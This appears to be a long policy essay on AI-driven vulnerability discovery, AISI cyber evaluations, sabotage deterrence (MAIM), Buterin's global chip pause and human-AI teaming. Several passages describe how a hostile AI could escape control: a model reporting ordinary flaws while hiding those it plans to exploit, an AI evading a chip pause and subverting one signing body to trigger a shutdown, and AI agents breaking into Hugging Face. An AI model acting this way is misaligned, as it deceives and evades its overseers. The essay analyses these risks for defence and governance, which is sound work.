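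OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, on 11 May (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). Its partners include Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM (ITPro, *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*). In June OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to verified defenders. In August it began supplying its cyber models to security companies for use in their own products (OpenAI, 2026, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*), which brings the models to many more organisations than partnerships alone could.

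Daybreak's published numbers are even larger than those from Anthropic's Glasswing, but the two can't be compared directly. *Daybreak securing the world* says that OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, has examined more than 30,000 codebases since March. People have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software has automatically marked more than 500,000 others as fixed. These are OpenAI's own counts, and a finding can be anything from a serious hole to a minor weakness.

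### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic paid six outside security firms to check some of the suspected flaws its models had found in open-source software. By late May, the firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Software maintainers have sometimes been less impressed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic later introduced a scanner for open-source projects, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports on curl. The maintainers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to assess the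 other nine. Curl is very well tested, so these results are weak evidence about other software, but they show that a reviewer at a security firm and a maintainer can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details, and rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and partly agreed. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch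 AI found much clearer evidence of a jump in the ability to write exploits, where it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

If older and cheaper models can find most of the flaws, neither defenders nor attackers need exclusive access to the best model to start looking. The best model's advantage in writing exploits helps defenders mainly by showing them which flaws are real and urgent.

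### From found to fixed

| What the count covers | Found or reported | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws reported to open-source projects by 22 May | 530 | 75 | Anthropic |
| All flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November | 7,349 | 217 | VulnCheck |

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which outside firms have reviewed 6,376. Anthropic has told maintainers about 5,087 of the candidates, and by its count they have fixed 12 per cent of those. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, divides the 217 fixes in the ledger by all 37,966 candidates and considers the result, 0.6 per cent, damning. But most of those candidates have not been reported to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they haven't heard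 about.

Even 12 per cent is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because many of the reports are recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 2,096 reported flaws in the ledger in early September. If that was close to the true total, more than half of the reports in November were less than two months old.

The 217 fixes also exclude partners' fixes to their own software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 as the outcome of the whole project, although Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (Punto Informatico) reports more than 9,300 patches by partners so far, against some 135,000 flaws, including those Anthropic found itself. The partner data come from only 33 organisations.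 These figures suggest that 7 per cent of the flaws have been fixed. The share may be higher because one patch can fix several flaws, but it is probably still low.

The largest delay is in reviewing candidate flaws, before anyone starts writing a patch. The outside firms have reviewed about 900 candidates a month since April. Anthropic has sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an outside review, leaving roughly 28,000 that nobody outside the company has looked at. At 900 a month, reviewing those would take more than two and a half years. Reviewers take the most serious first, so the wait for an important flaw should be much shorter. Sending reports without an outside review is faster, but it moves the work of checking them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

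Companies that fix their own code are much quicker. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used a weaker model than Mythos Preview to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI now both treat repair as the main problem. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August, Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* describes the same change at OpenAI.

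VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### What the UK's tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. One test simulates a company network with about 20 machines. To take it over completely, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

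AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. Results on a different simulated network are better evidence of progress. No model had taken over that network before, and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

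Other developers weren't far behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32 steps in three of ten attempts by AISI's count and two of ten by OpenAI's. OpenAI later reported seven of ten for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend considerably. Nobody knows yet whether progress has become faster or these two models were a single jump. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI needs harder tasks to find out.

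All of these tests are easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against it. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

### The defenders' head start

Developers can refuse to sell a closed model to attackers or watch how customers use it. They lose both options with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Defenders therefore have a head start that lasts from a closed model's release until an equally capable open one arrives.

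AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

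Whether that is enough depends on how quickly patches reach users. Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and find a flaw on day 30. The table shows the flaw's timeline in a well-staffed project and an overloaded one.

| | Well-staffed project | Overloaded project |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | day 30 | day 30 |
| Maintainers get a confirmed report | day 44 | day 120 |
| They release a patch | day 58 | day 180 |
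| Most users have installed it | day 103 | day 270 |
| An open model of equal skill appears | day 120 to 210 | day 120 to 210 |

The well-staffed project finishes 17 to 107 days early. Users of the overloaded project are exposed for 60 to 150 days. If the open model arrives after only four months, they have no patch to install for the first 60 days of that exposure.

Only some of these numbers come from measurements. The two weeks for the well-staffed project is the average time Anthropic says maintainers take to patch a high or critical flaw. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 they knew about, so the average probably leaves out the slow cases. The 45 days for installation is the industry's conventional wait between releasing a patch and publishing the details of the flaw. Many users take longer to install the patch, and some old machines never get it. The other delays are assumptions.

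The head start may also be longer or shorter than AISI's range. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by the British and American governments. They found that Kimi K3, an open model expected in late July, was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best American models at writing exploits. That was less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, so the gap hadn't closed by the early end of the range. But attackers don't have to wait for an open model if they can steal a closed one or get around its safeguards.

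### Why the advantage might change sides

AISI noticed that models kept getting further into its simulated networks as it spent more on computing. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the technology writer Drew Breunig, who concluded that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The volunteers who maintain free software might not have to bear that cost alone. A patch protects every user, so thousands of companies that depend on the same program could share the cost of searching it, while rival attackers mostly pay separately.

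Breunig's rule also assumes that there is always another flaw to find. The results for curl suggest that a well-searched program can have few flaws left that current models can detect, though a stronger model may find more. In October Anthropic said that an unreleased model had found flaws in several major programs, including Google's Chrome browser. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google had catalogued and patched 62 of the Chrome flaws. Defenders may therefore have to repeat the search with each new generation of models.

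In the long run, defenders can search a program for flaws before anyone uses it, which attackers can't do. If a developer fixes a flaw before release, nobody has to keep it secret or install a patch, so most of the delays in the timeline disappear. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer eventually, but considers the present period risky because models find flaws faster than people patch them.

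For some programs, developers could go further and prove mathematically that they lack certain kinds of flaw. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system. It had under 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. If AI systems can write such proofs with much less labour, many more programs could have them. A small, well-understood program can check a proof step by step, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They would still have to state correctly what the software should do, and a proof covers nothing outside that statement. Proving a bank's software correct wouldn't necessarily prevent fraud by a criminal who takes over a customer's email account and makes fake phone calls. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million in such a case.

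Old systems are the hardest to defend, because the companies that wrote their software may no longer exist to repair it. Even if new code becomes very secure, attackers could keep exploiting old code for decades.

### If the attacker had the better model

Throughout 2026, defenders have had access to the strongest models for finding flaws because the companies that built them chose to help. A hostile superintelligence would have the head start instead. Suppose it is four months ahead of the defenders' models and finds a flaw on day 30 that no weaker model can detect. The defenders get an equally good model on day 120. Even if they then work as fast as the well-staffed project, most users won't have the patch until day 223, so the attacker can use the flaw for more than six months. If its lead is seven months, it can use the flaw for more than nine months.

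During that time the defenders would depend on precautions that work against flaws they don't know about, such as limiting what each account can reach, requiring a second proof of identity and keeping detailed logs. In July, Hugging Face detected and cut off OpenAI's agents within two days of the break-in, but those agents were far from superintelligent. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks, which should give some idea of how much these precautions slow today's models.

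Defenders who use AI to search their code also need it to report what it finds. Mythos Preview appears to have done so. A model planning a later attack could earn its owners' trust by reporting thousands of ordinary flaws, while withholding the few it intended to exploit. Searching the same code with other developers' models would help, but only with flaws those models can find.

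## Stopping a single project before it pulls ahead

Defenders who would lose to a superintelligence might still be able to stop anyone from building one. Building one takes engineers and very large data centres, and governments can interfere with both. In January 2025 Buterin proposed a switch that would stop most of the world's AI chips at once. In March, Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer, and in November 2026 he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, preventing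 a superintelligence matters more than any plan for fighting one.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Each state therefore has a reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If all states know this, the threat of sabotage should deter them from seeking sole control.

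A state would first use spies and hackers to watch its rivals. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly sabotage the project, for example by altering the training code to make the model worse. It would next launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last step it would bomb the data centre. Yudkowsky suggested bombing in 2023 as a way to enforce an international ban. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, cites his view that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

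The comparison with nuclear weapons makes MAIM look stronger than it is. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 and staying out of it at 50. If it would lose only a data centre and some time to sabotage, failing might be worth 40. By the rule Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use for attackers, the state should race if its chance of success is above 17 per cent, so sabotage would have to work about five times in six to deter it. If failing meant a nuclear war worth −1,000, the state would need a chance of success above 95 per cent to justify racing, so even unreliable retaliation would deter it.

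### What the threat depends on

States first have to see each other's projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge in their MAIM proposal, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute lists the same difficulty among the limits of the nuclear analogy. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test on another continent, but from the outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let rivals inspect data centres, possibly with AI inspectors that reveal only whether anyone has broken the rules. That would help, but only at sites the owner has declared.

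The data centres must also stay vulnerable to attack. The largest are difficult to hide or protect, and under the MAIM proposal, companies would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. But a trained model is a file that can fit on a single disk. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. Once training is over, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the file or every data centre able to run it. Bombing therefore works best before training ends, when it is least clear what the project will produce.

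MIRI points out that deterrence requires a level of progress that outsiders can detect early enough to step in before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about the point where AI systems take over AI research almost entirely. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a project reaches that point.

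An uncertain threshold leads to attacks on the wrong projects. Suppose one in 50 large projects crosses the threshold in a given year, and that spies flag 90 per cent of those that do and 10 per cent of those that don't. Only 16 per cent of flagged projects would have crossed it, so about five in six attacks would hit projects that hadn't.

Finally, rivals have to believe the threat. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, a risk that is hard to justify over an ambiguous training run. A threat of secret cyber sabotage is easier to believe, but the victim can usually repair the damage. Under MAIM, states would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole framework.

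*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and MAIM is meant to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to people who think MAIM is too dangerous to adopt, but a weaker answer to Arnold, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't notice.

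### A switch for the world's AI chips

Buterin prefers legal liability, and proposes the hardware pause as a fallback if liability is too weak. He wants people to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

A simple version would require owners to register their chips and prove where the chips are. In the advanced version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shuts the chip down unless it receives a digital signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it.

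Each week the three bodies might sign a message containing the date, and each chip would check all three signatures before it continued running. If one body refused to sign, every chip would stop within a week. The message wouldn't name particular chips, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running and stop another's. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from secretly approving anyone.

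The switch would take years to become useful, because chips already in use don't have the component. If the world's computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, those chips would still make up more than 10 per cent of the total for over three years, so a 90 per cent cut would be impossible until then. A 99 per cent cut would be impossible for almost seven years. Owners might also disable the component or link large numbers of consumer chips, which Buterin exempts. He relies on random inspections to catch cheats.

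An AI that evaded a pause could gain a lot from it. Suppose a hostile AI secretly runs on unlocked chips with 1 per cent of the world's computing power. If a pause stops 99 per cent of the rest, the AI's share of the computing power still in use rises from 1 per cent to about half. The AI would therefore have a reason to cause a pause, and because chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, it would need to hack or persuade only one of them.

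A government that controlled one of the three bodies could abuse the same veto by threatening to shut down the world's AI unless it got what it wanted. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, there would be a 14 per cent chance of at least one accidental shutdown in any given year. A grace period would reduce that risk, but it would also give a dangerous project more time.

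### An algorithm found inside one company

Both proposals work best against a project that grows by adding chips. The hardest case for them is a sudden discovery, like the earlier example of a training method that makes models 1,000 times more capable. Its inventors could test it on a small model, where it would attract no attention, and then use it in their company's next big training run. The data centre would use as much electricity as before, so satellite pictures and chip registers would not reveal the discovery.

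A coalition has to learn of the discovery, agree on a response and carry it out while stopping the project would still help. The table compares a coalition that depends on spies with one that has an evaluator working inside the company. All the times are guesses.

| | Spies | Evaluator inside |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the discovery | 60 days | 3 days |
| Agree on a response | 14 days | 14 days |
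| Stop the chips | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 81 days | 24 days |

If the company needs a three-month training run, the coalition relying on spies stops it with nine days to spare, and the one relying on the evaluator with more than two months. If the discovery works with an existing model and takes only ten days to install, both coalitions are too late. Sabotage prepared in advance might save most of the week it takes to stop the chips, but both would still be too late, because most of the delay comes from noticing the discovery and agreeing on what to do.

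Sixty days may even be optimistic, because the company itself might not understand what it has. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and that attack left traces on another company's computers. If nobody leaks a discovery, outsiders might have no warning.

A pause is also less effective after such a discovery. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, a model 1,000 times as capable as its predecessor would still be ten times as capable after a 99 per cent cut in computing power. The pause would at least keep its owner from running many copies. Buterin argues that a cut of this size could decide a fast contest between people and a runaway AI. This is plausible if the AI has no chips outside the scheme.

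### What exists in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say the world lacks such tools today, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

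The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for the ability to brake, not for a pause. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but it gives outsiders no way to inspect or stop anything.

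Anthropic went further in September, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined his call.

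Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, who would examine the training process as well as finished models, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Of everything companies or governments had promised by late 2026, this is the most likely to reveal an algorithm found inside a company. It covers only one company, though Amodei wants governments to require the same access at Anthropic's competitors. The evaluators also can't stop a project themselves, so someone with that power would have to act on their report.

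The United States and China also held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the US announcement didn't specify a starting date, which incidents would count, or what each side would reveal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

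An incident channel lets governments share only what they already know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy expert Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He expects an agent's break-in to websites in either country to be a likely trigger. An algorithm that worked as its inventors hoped would not count as an incident. The channel could still make sabotage less dangerous, because a government whose data centres failed could ask whether the failure was an accident before retaliating.

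In November, Bessent added that the two countries expected to share good practice for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but neither leader announced inspections.

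Control over chips is the strongest measure any government uses to slow AI projects. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such rules can slow Chinese projects but not American ones. Buterin criticises export controls for this reason, describing their philosophy as "we trust our side, but not the other side".

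### Who controls the brake

An authority strong enough to stop any AI project would hold the kind of power that Buterin's decentralised world is supposed to avoid. MAIM needs no central authority, but it leaves enforcement to the few states that can spy on and sabotage a superpower's data centres. Other countries would have to hope that those states used the threat only against dangerous projects and not ordinary competitors.

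Buterin tries to limit the danger by making the pause apply to everyone or no one, so the three bodies could not use it to favour an ally or exempt an army. But they also could not stop one reckless company without stopping nearly all the world's industrial AI, including systems that hospitals and security teams rely on. They would probably hesitate to do that on the word of one evaluator. A switch that could stop only one project would be easier to use in time, but also much easier to abuse.

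Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. He expects that laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today. The authorities would then have to control laptops as well to keep people from building a superintelligence, but he exempted consumer hardware because he considers kill switches in people's own computers dystopian. He would use the pause to build the defences in d/acc, so that nobody would need to control every computer later.

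## Human-computer teams, from chess to research

Buterin's answer to superintelligence is for people to cooperate with computers far more closely than they do today. This helps only if a person still adds something to a strong machine, which can be tested by comparing the team with the machine alone. Comparing the team with the person alone reveals little, because almost anyone does better with a strong machine.

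### Kasparov's Advanced Chess

In May 1997 Kasparov lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by 3.5 to 2.5. He then proposed that people and computers play as partners, and in *The Chess Master and the Computer* he described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". The AI researcher Donald Michie had suggested the idea in 1972, and Vinge had put computer-assisted chess into a 1984 novel, *The Peace War*.

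Kasparov called his version Advanced Chess and played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998. He and Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Six games are a small sample, but a natural explanation is that Kasparov was better at calculating, and the engines did much of the calculating for both players.

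In 2005 the first large "freestyle" tournament allowed any kind of help, including engines, databases and other people. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it under the team name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that some of the grandmasters they competed against had ratings 1,000 points higher than theirs. In the final they beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and another strong player. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly choosing the amateurs' moves, which he denied.

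Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and usually picked no more than three candidate moves. The two players each analysed different lines, then compared the evaluations of two engines whose habits they knew well. Stephen had also tested the opening of one of the final games in hundreds of practice games between engines, so after 16 moves the team had more time on its clock than at the start.

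They sometimes overruled the engines. On move 23 of the same game, they moved their queen, although nearly every engine ranked the same pawn move first. They chose the queen move because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns, and they went on to win.

No engine playing alone did as well. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Another engine reached them without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine but a worse process.

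### The decline of the human contribution

The advantage that human-computer teams showed over computers in 2005 didn't last, though people still cite that result as evidence for it. A team running Hydra won the second tournament in 2006. By the sixth, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play alone. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that an engine on 32 processors came first in the qualifying stage without human help, and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone. Entrants who helped choose moves therefore qualified at about the same rate as those who didn't. None of the grandmasters qualified. An entry under the 2005 winner's name, ZackS, scored four points out of eight and came 54th, so the winning method of 2005 had either spread quickly or been less of an advantage than it seemed.

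The comparison is rough because some of the unassisted engines ran on very powerful computers. People still won the finals. Vasik Rajlich, an international master who had written one of the best engines, won the sixth. But in 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-assisted player came third. That year Kasparov still believed that a team with the right operator could beat any engine.

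Many players in 2007 wanted longer games, partly to give people a better chance to contribute. Correspondence chess gives players far more time. In world championship finals, they have 50 days for every ten moves and may use engines.

Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how correspondence chess has changed. Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. In 2017 he could still beat the reigning Russian champion with a new 12th move he had prepared. Engines had missed it because at first it seemed to lose a piece. In an older game, engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a dead draw, and Edwards found a different endgame that he could win. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a ChessBase interview from about 2018, also describes opening research as joint work between people and engines.

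Edwards dates the change to about 2021, when engines built on neural networks took over. In one game of the 32nd final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a pawn one square. He saw a plan to force the pawn further, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for either player to claim a draw. The game was drawn after 119 moves. He took the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed a clerical error by his opponent, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games.

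That player accounted for 13 of the 17 decisive games in the final, according to a forum count, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Of the 120 games without that player, 116 were draws, and The Spectator found only one ordinary win among them. The next final had no ordinary wins, and ten people share the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all of which followed the death of one of the players.

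These draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, since most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and there may be no room for a person to improve on the engine. They do show that extra time was not enough to preserve the human contribution. The players had five days for each move, so a faster connection to their engines would hardly have helped. The draws also support Buterin's complaint about *AI 2027*, since a player with an engine as good as the opponent's can hold a draw against almost anyone.

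### What experiments find outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

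Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 in creative tasks such as writing. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

It mattered even more which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, working together added 0.46 to the better partner's performance. Where the AI was better, it subtracted 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

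| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. A simple model shows how demanding that judgment is. Suppose the machine is right with probability *a*, the person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. Among the cases where exactly one of them is right, the machine is the one that is right in a share of

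*a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*))

When a person and an AI disagree and the person makes the final choice, the team beats the AI only if the person picks the right answer more often than the AI is right. For the hotel reviews, the AI is right in 69 per cent of disagreements. The team's accuracy implies that people picked correctly in only about 60 per cent of them, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. For the birds, people picked correctly about 86 per cent of the time, well above the 61 per cent they would have achieved by always trusting themselves.

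As the machine improves, this becomes very hard. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time must settle 69 per cent of these cases correctly to improve on a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the person must settle 96 per cent of them correctly, and if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, 99.6 per cent. Even a person who always picked correctly would then raise the team's accuracy only from 99.9 to 99.98 per cent. Something like this probably happened in chess.

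Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 below whichever partner did better alone. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether this gap has grown since 2024, but better AI has clearly not eliminated it.

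In the newer analysis, the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies may have exaggerated the gains over people alone. All the papers analyzed had gone through peer review, which takes time, so many probably tested models that are now well out of date.

A 2024 medical trial shows the same pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

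Teams may do better if they divide the work in advance, so that nobody has to second-guess a stronger partner. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, than teams that didn't. However, experimenters may have divided the work mainly in tasks that suited it. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, too few to be sure of a gain.

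### Steering and reviewing AI agents at work

AI research is a harder test than spotting fake reviews, because the work takes hours and has no answer key. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the AI agents used by the company's own researchers were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

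OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex tasks. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that people add value to current models. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the sessions, some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, and nobody reran the same tasks without the researchers. A large minority of the successful tasks also involved no intervention.

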